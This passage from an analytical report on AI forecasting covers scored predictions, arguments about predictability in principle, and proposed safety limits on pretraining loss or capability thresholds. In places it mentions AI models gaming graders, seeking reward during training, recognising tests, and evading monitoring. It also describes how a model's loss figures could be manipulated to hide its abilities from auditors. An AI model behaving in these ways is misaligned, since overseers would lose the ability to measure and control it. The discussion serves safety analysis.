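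The 65% figure is an average of category averages. Averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%, but it dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some predictions about compute. The SWE-bench forecast was among the scenario's clearest misses, so part of the apparent improvement may come from dropping those predictions.

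The writers also judged their predictions about events that can't be measured with a simple number. They had correctly predicted that agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users, while coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. They were wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects and put much more effort into acquiring chips by mid-2026.

The 75% figure means that progress was slower than in the scenario, but most other forecasters had expected it to be slower still. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. It described the course of events its writers thought single most likely. Its dates were earlier than their median forecast because they thought long delays were more plausible than much faster progress. If events happen later than in the scenario, that alone doesn't show that their probabilities were too optimistic.

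Its most important predictions remain untested. If the 75% pace continued, then by mid-2027 the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The mid-2027 date extrapolates a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to reduce the pace before AI-driven research raised it.

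### A famous problem in mathematics

Grace's survey of December 2024 asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. OpenAI published a proof for one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

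A date like 2054 depends partly on the analysts' judgement. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The wording of a question can also change the answers substantially, and people optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But optimistic respondents would have made the date too early, so their overrepresentation cannot explain why it was so late.

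Other forecasters did better but still did not expect the result so soon. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The question required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so they were forecasting a later date than that of the proof.

LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year, and even 81% implies only about 10%. The figures don't show how soon the experts expected a solution.

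Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He had underestimated how quickly models would master FrontierMath, and had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. The first mistake was about a trend, but he could not have learned the size of that gap from any trend in benchmark scores. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the result. He did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

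### Ten specific tasks

Cotra's January forecasts also covered ten tasks that models could not yet do. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. The table shows her August verdicts from *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Easier task | Verdict | Harder task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
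| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 after similar practice | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | A basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
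| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper for a leading journal | Ambiguous |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, models should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. They had completed two or three of the easier tasks with more than four months left, which is compatible with those probabilities. Cotra judged that models were reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and organising and video roughly on schedule.

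Verdicts on these forecasts also depend on their exact wording. AI had proved new results good enough for a leading journal, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra thought AI had beaten her forecast in spirit, because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

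### Revenue and the wider economy

Revenue grew faster than most forecasters expected. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. Cotra forecast $17 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the survey's error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when annualized revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

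Forecasts of revenue for 2026 were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Extending 2025's growth, when revenue multiplied by about 4.8, would also have given too low a figure, roughly $75 billion by the end of July, even with xAI included. *AI 2027*, which had been slightly too low for 2025, predicted that the largest company would be earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

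Todd, who expected faster growth, forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. That might prove too high, though he expected the result to fall within his range.

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd and most others expected no large effects on total output or employment by 2026, and there have been none. Because they were forecasting no change, their accuracy is little evidence that anyone could predict when large effects will begin. By the end of 2025, AI was assisting 5.7% of work tasks, somewhat more than the typical forecast of 4%.

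Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The largest error in *AI 2027* was also about public attention to AI, although its writers now doubt that the survey question captures how prominent AI has become.

### Superforecasters, experts, company leaders and trends

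Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

The evidence for this ranking is mixed. Superforecasters were clearly further off than experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. In LEAP, the two groups usually agree, and when they differ, experts have tended to predict more progress. But superforecasters predicted that AI would complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts predicted. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters also raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

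Company leaders' forecasts are harder to compare with those of either group because leaders usually don't give probabilities, and nobody asks them all the same questions. Todd's rule for interpreting their forecasts is also very forgiving, since it allows the event to happen on time or take three times as long.

Extending a simple trend would have beaten many of these forecasters, if they had chosen the right trend. Assuming that time horizons double every four months gave better forecasts for 2026 than the LEAP medians did. The older time-horizon trend did about as badly as the LEAP panel, and extending revenue at any previously seen growth rate gave forecasts that were too low. People can do better than a formula by noticing that a trend has changed, but most forecasters in this period noticed late or gave the change too little weight.

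### Weaknesses in the record

Few of the forecasts have outcomes yet, and those that do are not independent, because a speedup in AI progress affects many of them at once. If the errors on each pair of forecasts have a correlation of 0.3, 20 forecasts provide about as much information on a forecaster's general bias as three independent ones.

Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will also look good while progress is accelerating, whether or not they had a sound reason to expect it. They would have done badly in 2025 on SWE-bench, one of the most closely watched benchmarks, because scores rose less than forecasters expected. A slowdown would test whether people who did well recently can also tell when to lower their forecasts.

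Many of the people who scored these forecasts have a stake in the result. Todd, Cotra and the *AI 2027* team graded their own predictions. Lifland entered the AI Digest survey, decided how its questions had turned out and chose its scoring method. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he reports that he kept his own entry anonymous for that reason, and that three colleagues placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These scorers published their mistakes as well as their successes, and others can check most of the figures, but the scorers still had to choose which predictions to include and how to count unclear cases.

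Readers can also misunderstand what forecasters were asked. One LEAP question described several possible states of AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say that each had come closest to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a probability, then corrected the wording after readers objected (discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). The predicted share can differ from the probability because an expert who was 90% sure of slow progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to disagree.

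Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has so far shown little about whose longer-run forecasts are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

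## Are the hard cases unpredictable in principle or only with present methods?

Some of the hard cases are partly unpredictable in principle, but the known arguments for such limits apply mainly to an AI system's exact actions. Its results and failure rates may still be predictable. Much of the remaining error comes from missing measurements or from changes in how companies build AI.

### Four reasons why forecasts fail

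A forecast can fail because of chance, because small differences grow, because the forecaster lacks a useful measurement, or because the process has changed, and each cause leaves different evidence.

| Reason for the error | Observation that reveals it | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the process | Repeated runs from the same start still differ | An agent's software picks tokens at random |
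| Amplification of small differences | Runs from identical starts match, but separate after a tiny change | A rounding error changes one token, and then the actions that follow |
| Missing measurement | The error shrinks when the forecaster learns more about the same process | Hints reveal progress in small models that score zero |
| A change in the process | A method that used to work starts to miss in one direction, until someone refits it | OpenAI's pretraining loss after February 2026 |

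Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30% of attempts at unfamiliar ones, and both kinds are equally common. A forecaster who can't tell them apart predicts a 60% chance of success every time and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster who can tell them apart has an expected score of 0.15. The first forecaster's extra 0.09 of error comes from not knowing which kind of task the agent faces, and the remaining 0.15 comes from differences between repeated attempts at the same kind of task. If an update lowers both success rates by 20 percentage points, the second forecaster's expected error rises to 0.19 until they notice the change.

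The spread between repeated runs sets a minimum forecast error only for a forecaster who doesn't know what differs between the runs. Computers usually produce "random" tokens with a formula that starts from a particular number, called the seed. If an engineer fixes the seed, the order of the arithmetic and everything the agent reads, the runs become identical and the minimum error falls to zero. Training runs also use a seed, and reusing it with the same software can produce the same model again. But a developer learns what a seed leads to only by training with it, so before the first run they have to treat its effect as random.

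To study amplification, an experimenter can make the initial difference between runs smaller and measure how much longer they stay similar. In the atmosphere, this test distinguishes simple chaos from the stricter limit on prediction that Lorenz proposed. With an agent, the experimenter could change one word of its instructions, but can't make the difference smaller than one token without removing it entirely.

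If new information reduces a forecast's error, the part it removed came from missing information. But if the error stays the same, the forecaster may have measured the wrong thing, so even a long list of failed methods can't prove that something is unpredictable in principle.

A developer who suspects that a new training method caused a failed prediction can test this by training a model of the new size with the old method. If the old formula predicts that model's loss, the new method explains the failure. If not, the formula fails at that size even without the change in method.

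### Predicting the winner without the moves

The best-known argument for a limit in principle is that forecasters cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a mind greater than his own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, applies the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its exact moves, but they could predict that it would usually win.

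The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the same situation with human players in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he imagines watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win.

The winner of a game can be far easier to predict than the moves. Suppose an observer gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance at every turn, and these forecasts are well calibrated. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is still only about 1 in 10⁵². Yet the same observer might correctly give the stronger player a 95% chance of winning.

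The forecast of a game's result contains information that the forecasts of individual moves do not. Arbital illustrates this with a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer would give for Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecast of the result is very different. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the observer missed, so the observer should expect to lose sooner.

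Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without knowing which turns the friend will take, as long as he knows that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough, and knows the city. A reader replied that this isn't strange, because the same is true of a thermostat. Someone can predict that a room will stay at 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on.

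The result is predictable because the system corrects deviations from its target. A forecaster can test for this by disturbing the system. For example, if a road is closed, the driver finds another route and still arrives. The average January temperature is predictable for a different reason, since the atmosphere has no target.

For AI systems, the hardest condition to meet is knowing the goal. Chess has a single goal that everyone knows, but two versions of the same o3 checkpoint behaved very differently after learning different things about their grader. A forecaster who knew the model's capability but not its version could not have predicted the result well. Greater capability makes a result more certain only for someone who knows what the system is trying to achieve, and it can make the forecast worse if the forecaster is wrong about that.

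The limit on predicting moves also has exceptions. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, a person can work out the best move, so no program can surprise them by playing better. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the limit only to predictions made "without machine aid". Someone with a copy of Deep Blue can predict its move by running the copy on the same position.

### A proof about superintelligence

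In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The proof is about predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently". Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and compares them to predicting a physical process without tracking each atom. He also quotes writers who expected to predict a good deal about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing agents predictable, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out.

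Even for specific actions, the proof doesn't establish how often a person could predict correctly. A club player might guess nine out of ten of a champion's moves and still lose because of the tenth. The proof also equates predicting a decision with being able to make it unaided, but a person can get the prediction by running a copy of the system, without doing the thinking.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, though safer AI is still achievable. The impossibility doesn't follow from the proof alone, because a developer might be able to rule out a result without predicting the AI's actions, just as a chemist can be confident that no sequence of ordinary chemical reactions will turn lead into gold. Ruling out a result depends on how well people understand the domain. We understand human psychology much less well than chemistry, so a superintelligence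 might find ways to influence people that nobody had thought to rule out.

He also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, such things as whether it will ever produce a certain output. The theorem doesn't prevent someone from determining this for a particular program. It also assumes that programs can take inputs of any length. A language model with a fixed limit on its input and output has a finite number of cases, so in principle somebody could check them all. In practice this would take too much computation, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of only 100 tokens.

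### Programs without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out what they will do is to carry out essentially the same computation step by step. A coin that someone turns over every minute is reducible, because we can use a simple rule to work out which side will be up after a million minutes. An irreducible system has no such rule, even if we know its starting state and equations perfectly. This limit therefore differs from chaos, where predictions fail because we don't know the starting state exactly.

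*Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) concludes that no set of rules can guarantee that a computationally irreducible AI system will never do anything bad. It also argues that every such system has "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning particular features that are predictable.

He thought that ChatGPT's own computation was mostly too shallow to be irreducible, because information passes through the network only once for each token. But he accepted that a model could probably carry out any computation in principle by writing out its steps and reading them back. Reasoning models and agents now do much more of this, so his argument applies less well to them.

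Wolfram's essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) shows how irreducibility could produce unexpected failures. He examined huge numbers of tiny programs that read a number n and seem to return n + 1. Some of them fail with no warning to someone testing the numbers in order. One is right for every number from 0 to 14, then returns 20 for 15. A slightly larger program is right up to 62, then returns 72 for 63.

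The first program's failure rate is nevertheless easy to measure. It fails on every number whose binary form ends in 1111, which is one number in 16. A test of 100 numbers drawn at random from a large range would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one failure. Testing numbers in order from the smallest is misleading because small numbers are not a fair sample of the numbers the program will be given later. Tests of language models have the same weakness when users ask different questions from the ones the testers asked.

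Wolfram could also prove that some of the programs are correct for every input. For others, he could neither find a failure nor rule one out. One program, designed to double its input, worked for every size he tried up to 100,000. The number of steps it took stayed close to 7.16 times the input, with fluctuations that looked random. The trend was therefore predictable, but he had no guarantee that the program would never fail.

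### Looking at larger blocks

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2003) tested whether a system that is hard to predict in detail becomes easier to predict in outline. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, which gives 256 possible rules.

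They divided each row into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that predicted those values exactly without tracking individual cells. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow a simple rule, in which a black region loses one block from each end every three steps. We can therefore predict that ten black blocks in a row will be gone after 15 steps without simulating the individual cells.

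The researchers found block rules for 240 of the 256 automata, but some of these rules were as complex as the originals, so fewer than 240 became easy to predict. Rule 110 was the only automaton known to be irreducible. Rule 146 may not be, since nobody had proved it. The one simple block rule they found for rule 110 shows only that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start, a forecast that is correct but not useful. They found no block rule for the remaining 16 automata and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

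Useful forecasts of averages and rates may therefore exist even for an irreducible system, but for AI systems researchers have to find out case by case whether they do. Pretraining loss and the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour are already predictable at this coarser level.

### Abilities that became easier to predict

Forecasts of some hard cases have improved, which is another reason to doubt that the hard cases are unpredictable in principle. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) compared two claims about larger models. The first, that loss falls along a power law as compute grows, could turn out to be false, for example if the loss stopped falling. The second is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly, which they argued no result could refute because the claim doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

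Part of the problem is the definition of an emergent ability, which Schaeffer and colleagues give as one that appears both sharply and unpredictably. On that definition, an ability stops being emergent as soon as someone learns to forecast it. The claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable is therefore true by definition, and it is not evidence about whether a better method could predict them.

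Hinted scaling laws later provided a way to predict some abilities. They greatly reduced the prediction error for the same models, so most of the original error came from missing measurements or a badly chosen curve. Some of the remaining error comes from chance differences between random seeds.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubted that existing tests measure the right things. Psychologists know roughly which abilities children develop and in what order, so they know what to test for. Nobody has a comparable account of AI systems. A researcher might predict a test score accurately without knowing what it implies about the model's behaviour elsewhere. This is a problem with present measurements rather than a limit in principle, but it could last a long time.

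### How well the comparison with weather holds

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that loss is predictable, like average weather, but that the arrival of a specific ability, such as arithmetic or coding, is as hard to predict as the weather on a particular day. The economist Robin Hanson used the distinction between weather and climate in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em* (2016) to defend the forecasts in his book about a future society of emulated human minds.

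When Amodei returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said that the technology had grown overall about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. This fits the comparison, although his memory of what he expected is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast.

The comparison with weather holds best for a finished model in steady use. An agent's success rate can remain predictable long after its exact steps are not, just as climate remains predictable beyond the range of weather forecasts. Researchers can also run an agent many times and use the spread of results as forecasters use an ensemble of weather simulations.

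Forecasting when AI systems will gain an ability is more like forecasting the year in which a shrinking glacier will disappear than like forecasting the weather. Once a developer's models can add large numbers, its later models usually can too, whereas a hot day is little help in predicting the weather two months later. The forecaster needs to know how fast the gradual change is happening and where the threshold lies.

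Weather forecasters also have two advantages that AI forecasters lack. Their physical equations apply to storms that have never happened before, whereas a scaling law is a curve fitted to one training method and may fail for another. They can check hundreds of forecasts a year in nearly the same climate, whereas OpenAI's loss record is much shorter and its slope changed partway through. A 30-year average is a useful baseline for January temperatures, but AI has had no equally stable period to average over.

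AI developers can also react to forecasts. If a company predicts 100 serious failures in 100,000 conversations and then prevents 90 of them by fixing the model, only ten will occur. The forecast will look ten times too high, even if it was exactly right about the model before the fix. A rain forecast doesn't change the rain, but a climate forecast can lead people to cut emissions, so climate scientists make separate forecasts for different levels of emissions.

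The ability to react gives people only partial control. An essay published by CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that people have more influence over "technological weather", such as how companies design and use today's systems, than over real weather. But that doesn't mean they can choose the technological climate, which is a technology's long-term course. Once countries compete over a technology, any one political group will find it hard to change that course.

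The biggest advantage AI forecasters have over weather forecasters is that they can rerun the system they are predicting, which is impossible with the atmosphere. A developer can copy a model exactly, return an agent to the moment before a mistake, change one word and compare the results. A company that fixes its model can also keep an unfixed copy to check the original forecast.

A rerun of a copied model may still differ from what happens in use, because the copy doesn't include the model's users, the websites it visits or the other agents it interacts with. Retraining a leading model many times would cost too much. Forecasters can't copy next year's models at all, because the developers may not yet have invented the methods they will use to build them.

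## Can safety limits rest on the quantities that are predictable?

Safety limits can rest only partly on predictable quantities, because the link between those quantities and danger is hard to predict. Before a large training run, a developer can often estimate whether the model will cross a limit on pretraining loss, but not which new abilities it will have if it does. A limit on tested abilities is closer to the harm it is meant to prevent, but the developer has to train the model before testing it, and then needs a forecast to cover the time until the next test.

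### A common limit on loss

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow development together. His call left open how to measure the pace, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. Two months later, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed measuring it by pretraining loss and published the company's own figures as a first step. The figures showed competitors where OpenAI stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

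*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki wants companies to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models, and how to challenge the arguments for their safety, by the time anyone first uses one. He also wants them to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that no company would cross until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He did not propose a number for the first limit or say who would enforce it.

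Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, and that loss measures this improvement no matter how much of the research AI systems do. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, and the main current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Ability tests would then be harder to trust.

Another advantage of a limit on loss is that a company could estimate beforehand whether a training run would cross it, and avoid the run if so. OpenAI estimated GPT-4's final loss in this way, from much smaller models. If the limit is instead a score on an ability test, the company usually learns that a model has crossed it only after the run.

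### The abilities expected at each loss

According to KIberblick, Pachocki links GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 with fluent conversation. According to overfeed.news, he links a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. That range is 0.06 to 0.08 below 0.76, which is about as far as loss fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

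A 1% error in a loss forecast near 0.70 is only 0.007, so a good scaling law could show whether a planned model would fall in this range. The forecast that new abilities will appear there is much less reliable, because it extrapolates from a handful of past examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

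The examples also depend on what developers did after pretraining. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 but could do far more. With better reinforcement learning, a model with a loss above 0.76 might have produced the mathematics results, and with worse training, a lower loss might have been necessary.

A company can stay within a limit without knowing when it would otherwise cross it, but that date determines how long researchers have to reach the milestone. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI since February 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. At the earlier pace, the same drop would take nearly three years.

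### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic 12 days after Pachocki's post. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But his main concern was to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, without human oversight. He saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit for this purpose, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

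- Loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning.
- Companies can change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test.
- A limit would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The table shows some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
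|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on loss would leave companies free to shift effort into reinforcement learning. This could directly increase some risks, such as the reward-seeking that grew during the o3 training run.

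Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely related than loss to the harms he wants to prevent, but companies have much less experience forecasting them.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. He measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, corrected for differences in how models split text into tokens, and fitted the equation

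index = a − b × loss + c × release date

Among models with the same loss, the capability index rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (the coefficient c, 95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (35% to 75%).

If this result also holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could slow progress by at most about half. A gain of 20 points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would then take nearly three years instead of 18 months. Given the interval around Ivanov's estimate, it could take anywhere from two years to a little over four.

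Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer, especially if companies adopt a limit. They would then have to improve models through later training or more compute per answer, and would probably invest more in both. His data come from companies that were free to improve pretraining as well.

OpenAI's record is another reason for doubt. Its score rose by 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss, while Epoch AI estimated a gain of 16.6 points a year for the best models from all companies. OpenAI's gain includes the effect of introducing reasoning models, which Ivanov's sample leaves out because all 19 of his models are reasoning models. The jump may have been a one-off, but another new method could produce a similar one while companies stayed within the limit.

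Progress at fixed loss could also be slower than Ivanov's estimate if further gains from reinforcement learning require better pretrained models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes it as unclear whether they do, and as plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build more capable AI without crossing the limit.

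### Comparing companies and preventing evasion

Larsen and colleagues list four problems with loss that Pachocki himself acknowledged. It is hard to compare between companies, it isn't directly connected to tests that companies could act on, it doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The comparison between companies is probably the easiest problem to fix. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their loss per token, so Anthropic would look closer to a simple limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared set of test texts.

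Not knowing the lowest possible loss makes it harder to judge what a small fall in loss means. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the reducible loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only a twentieth if the minimum is 0.30.

Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives a probability of zero to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick. A subtler one would be to make all the model's probabilities more even without changing which token is most probable. The measured loss would usually rise, but the model would give the same answers at temperature zero. Auditors would therefore need access to the training methods and data, and might have to train a model further to reveal abilities that its developer had hidden.

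A limit on loss would also let companies keep discovering better training methods without using them in large runs. If somebody stole those methods, or a company abandoned the limit, progress could catch up quickly. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may be an example of such catching up, if gw is right that it came from two years of accumulated improvements.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect it to slow development, and think companies could amend it as problems appeared. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted the discovery of better pretraining methods.

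### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Company safety frameworks usually start from abilities that could cause harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each capability threshold with protections. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model that reaches it needs protections such as filters on its answers, controlled access, and security against theft. A model reaches a higher threshold, for new kinds of weapons, if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

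Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not have adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Pachocki's common limits are also meant to apply to all the leading companies, but nobody has agreed to them yet.

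It can be difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

A doubling of the rate of progress can meet the current version of this threshold. Anthropic later decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not triggered it, but Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was too close to a doubling, and too uncertain, to settle the question alone.

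### Safety margins between tests

Developers test models at intervals, so they need a margin of safety to cover progress between tests. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The distance needed depends on how much those abilities might improve before the next test.

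The original policy set this margin at a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because it could not predict the margin confidently with its methods, and had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them.

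Figures in the current policy show how such a margin could fail. In its example, a developer triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency in a year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in the same time.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in six months | How long a sixfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
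| 9 times | 3 times | About 10 months |
| 81 times | 9 times | About 5 months |

At the slower rate, a developer that tested every six months with a sixfold margin would test again well before a model crossed the threshold, but at the faster rate a model could cross it before the next test.

This calculation also assumes that dangerous abilities improve smoothly with effective compute. If training runs of the same size differ by chance in whether they acquire an ability, one model's failure is weak evidence of how close the next is to success. Weak testing methods can also make a model seem further from a threshold than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had not let models make several attempts or write out their reasoning. For tasks with worked solutions, testing models with hints might give a better estimate of how far they are from the threshold.

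Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually overcome the ways AI models now fail, and he doubts that current tests would reveal such a sudden change in advance. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, expert teams used the model to plan difficult research. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but asked what result would have counted as crossing it.

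### When the forecasts are wrong

The two kinds of limit fail in different ways when dangerous abilities arrive earlier or later than expected.

| Kind of limit | Abilities arrive sooner than expected | Abilities arrive later than expected |
|---|---|---|
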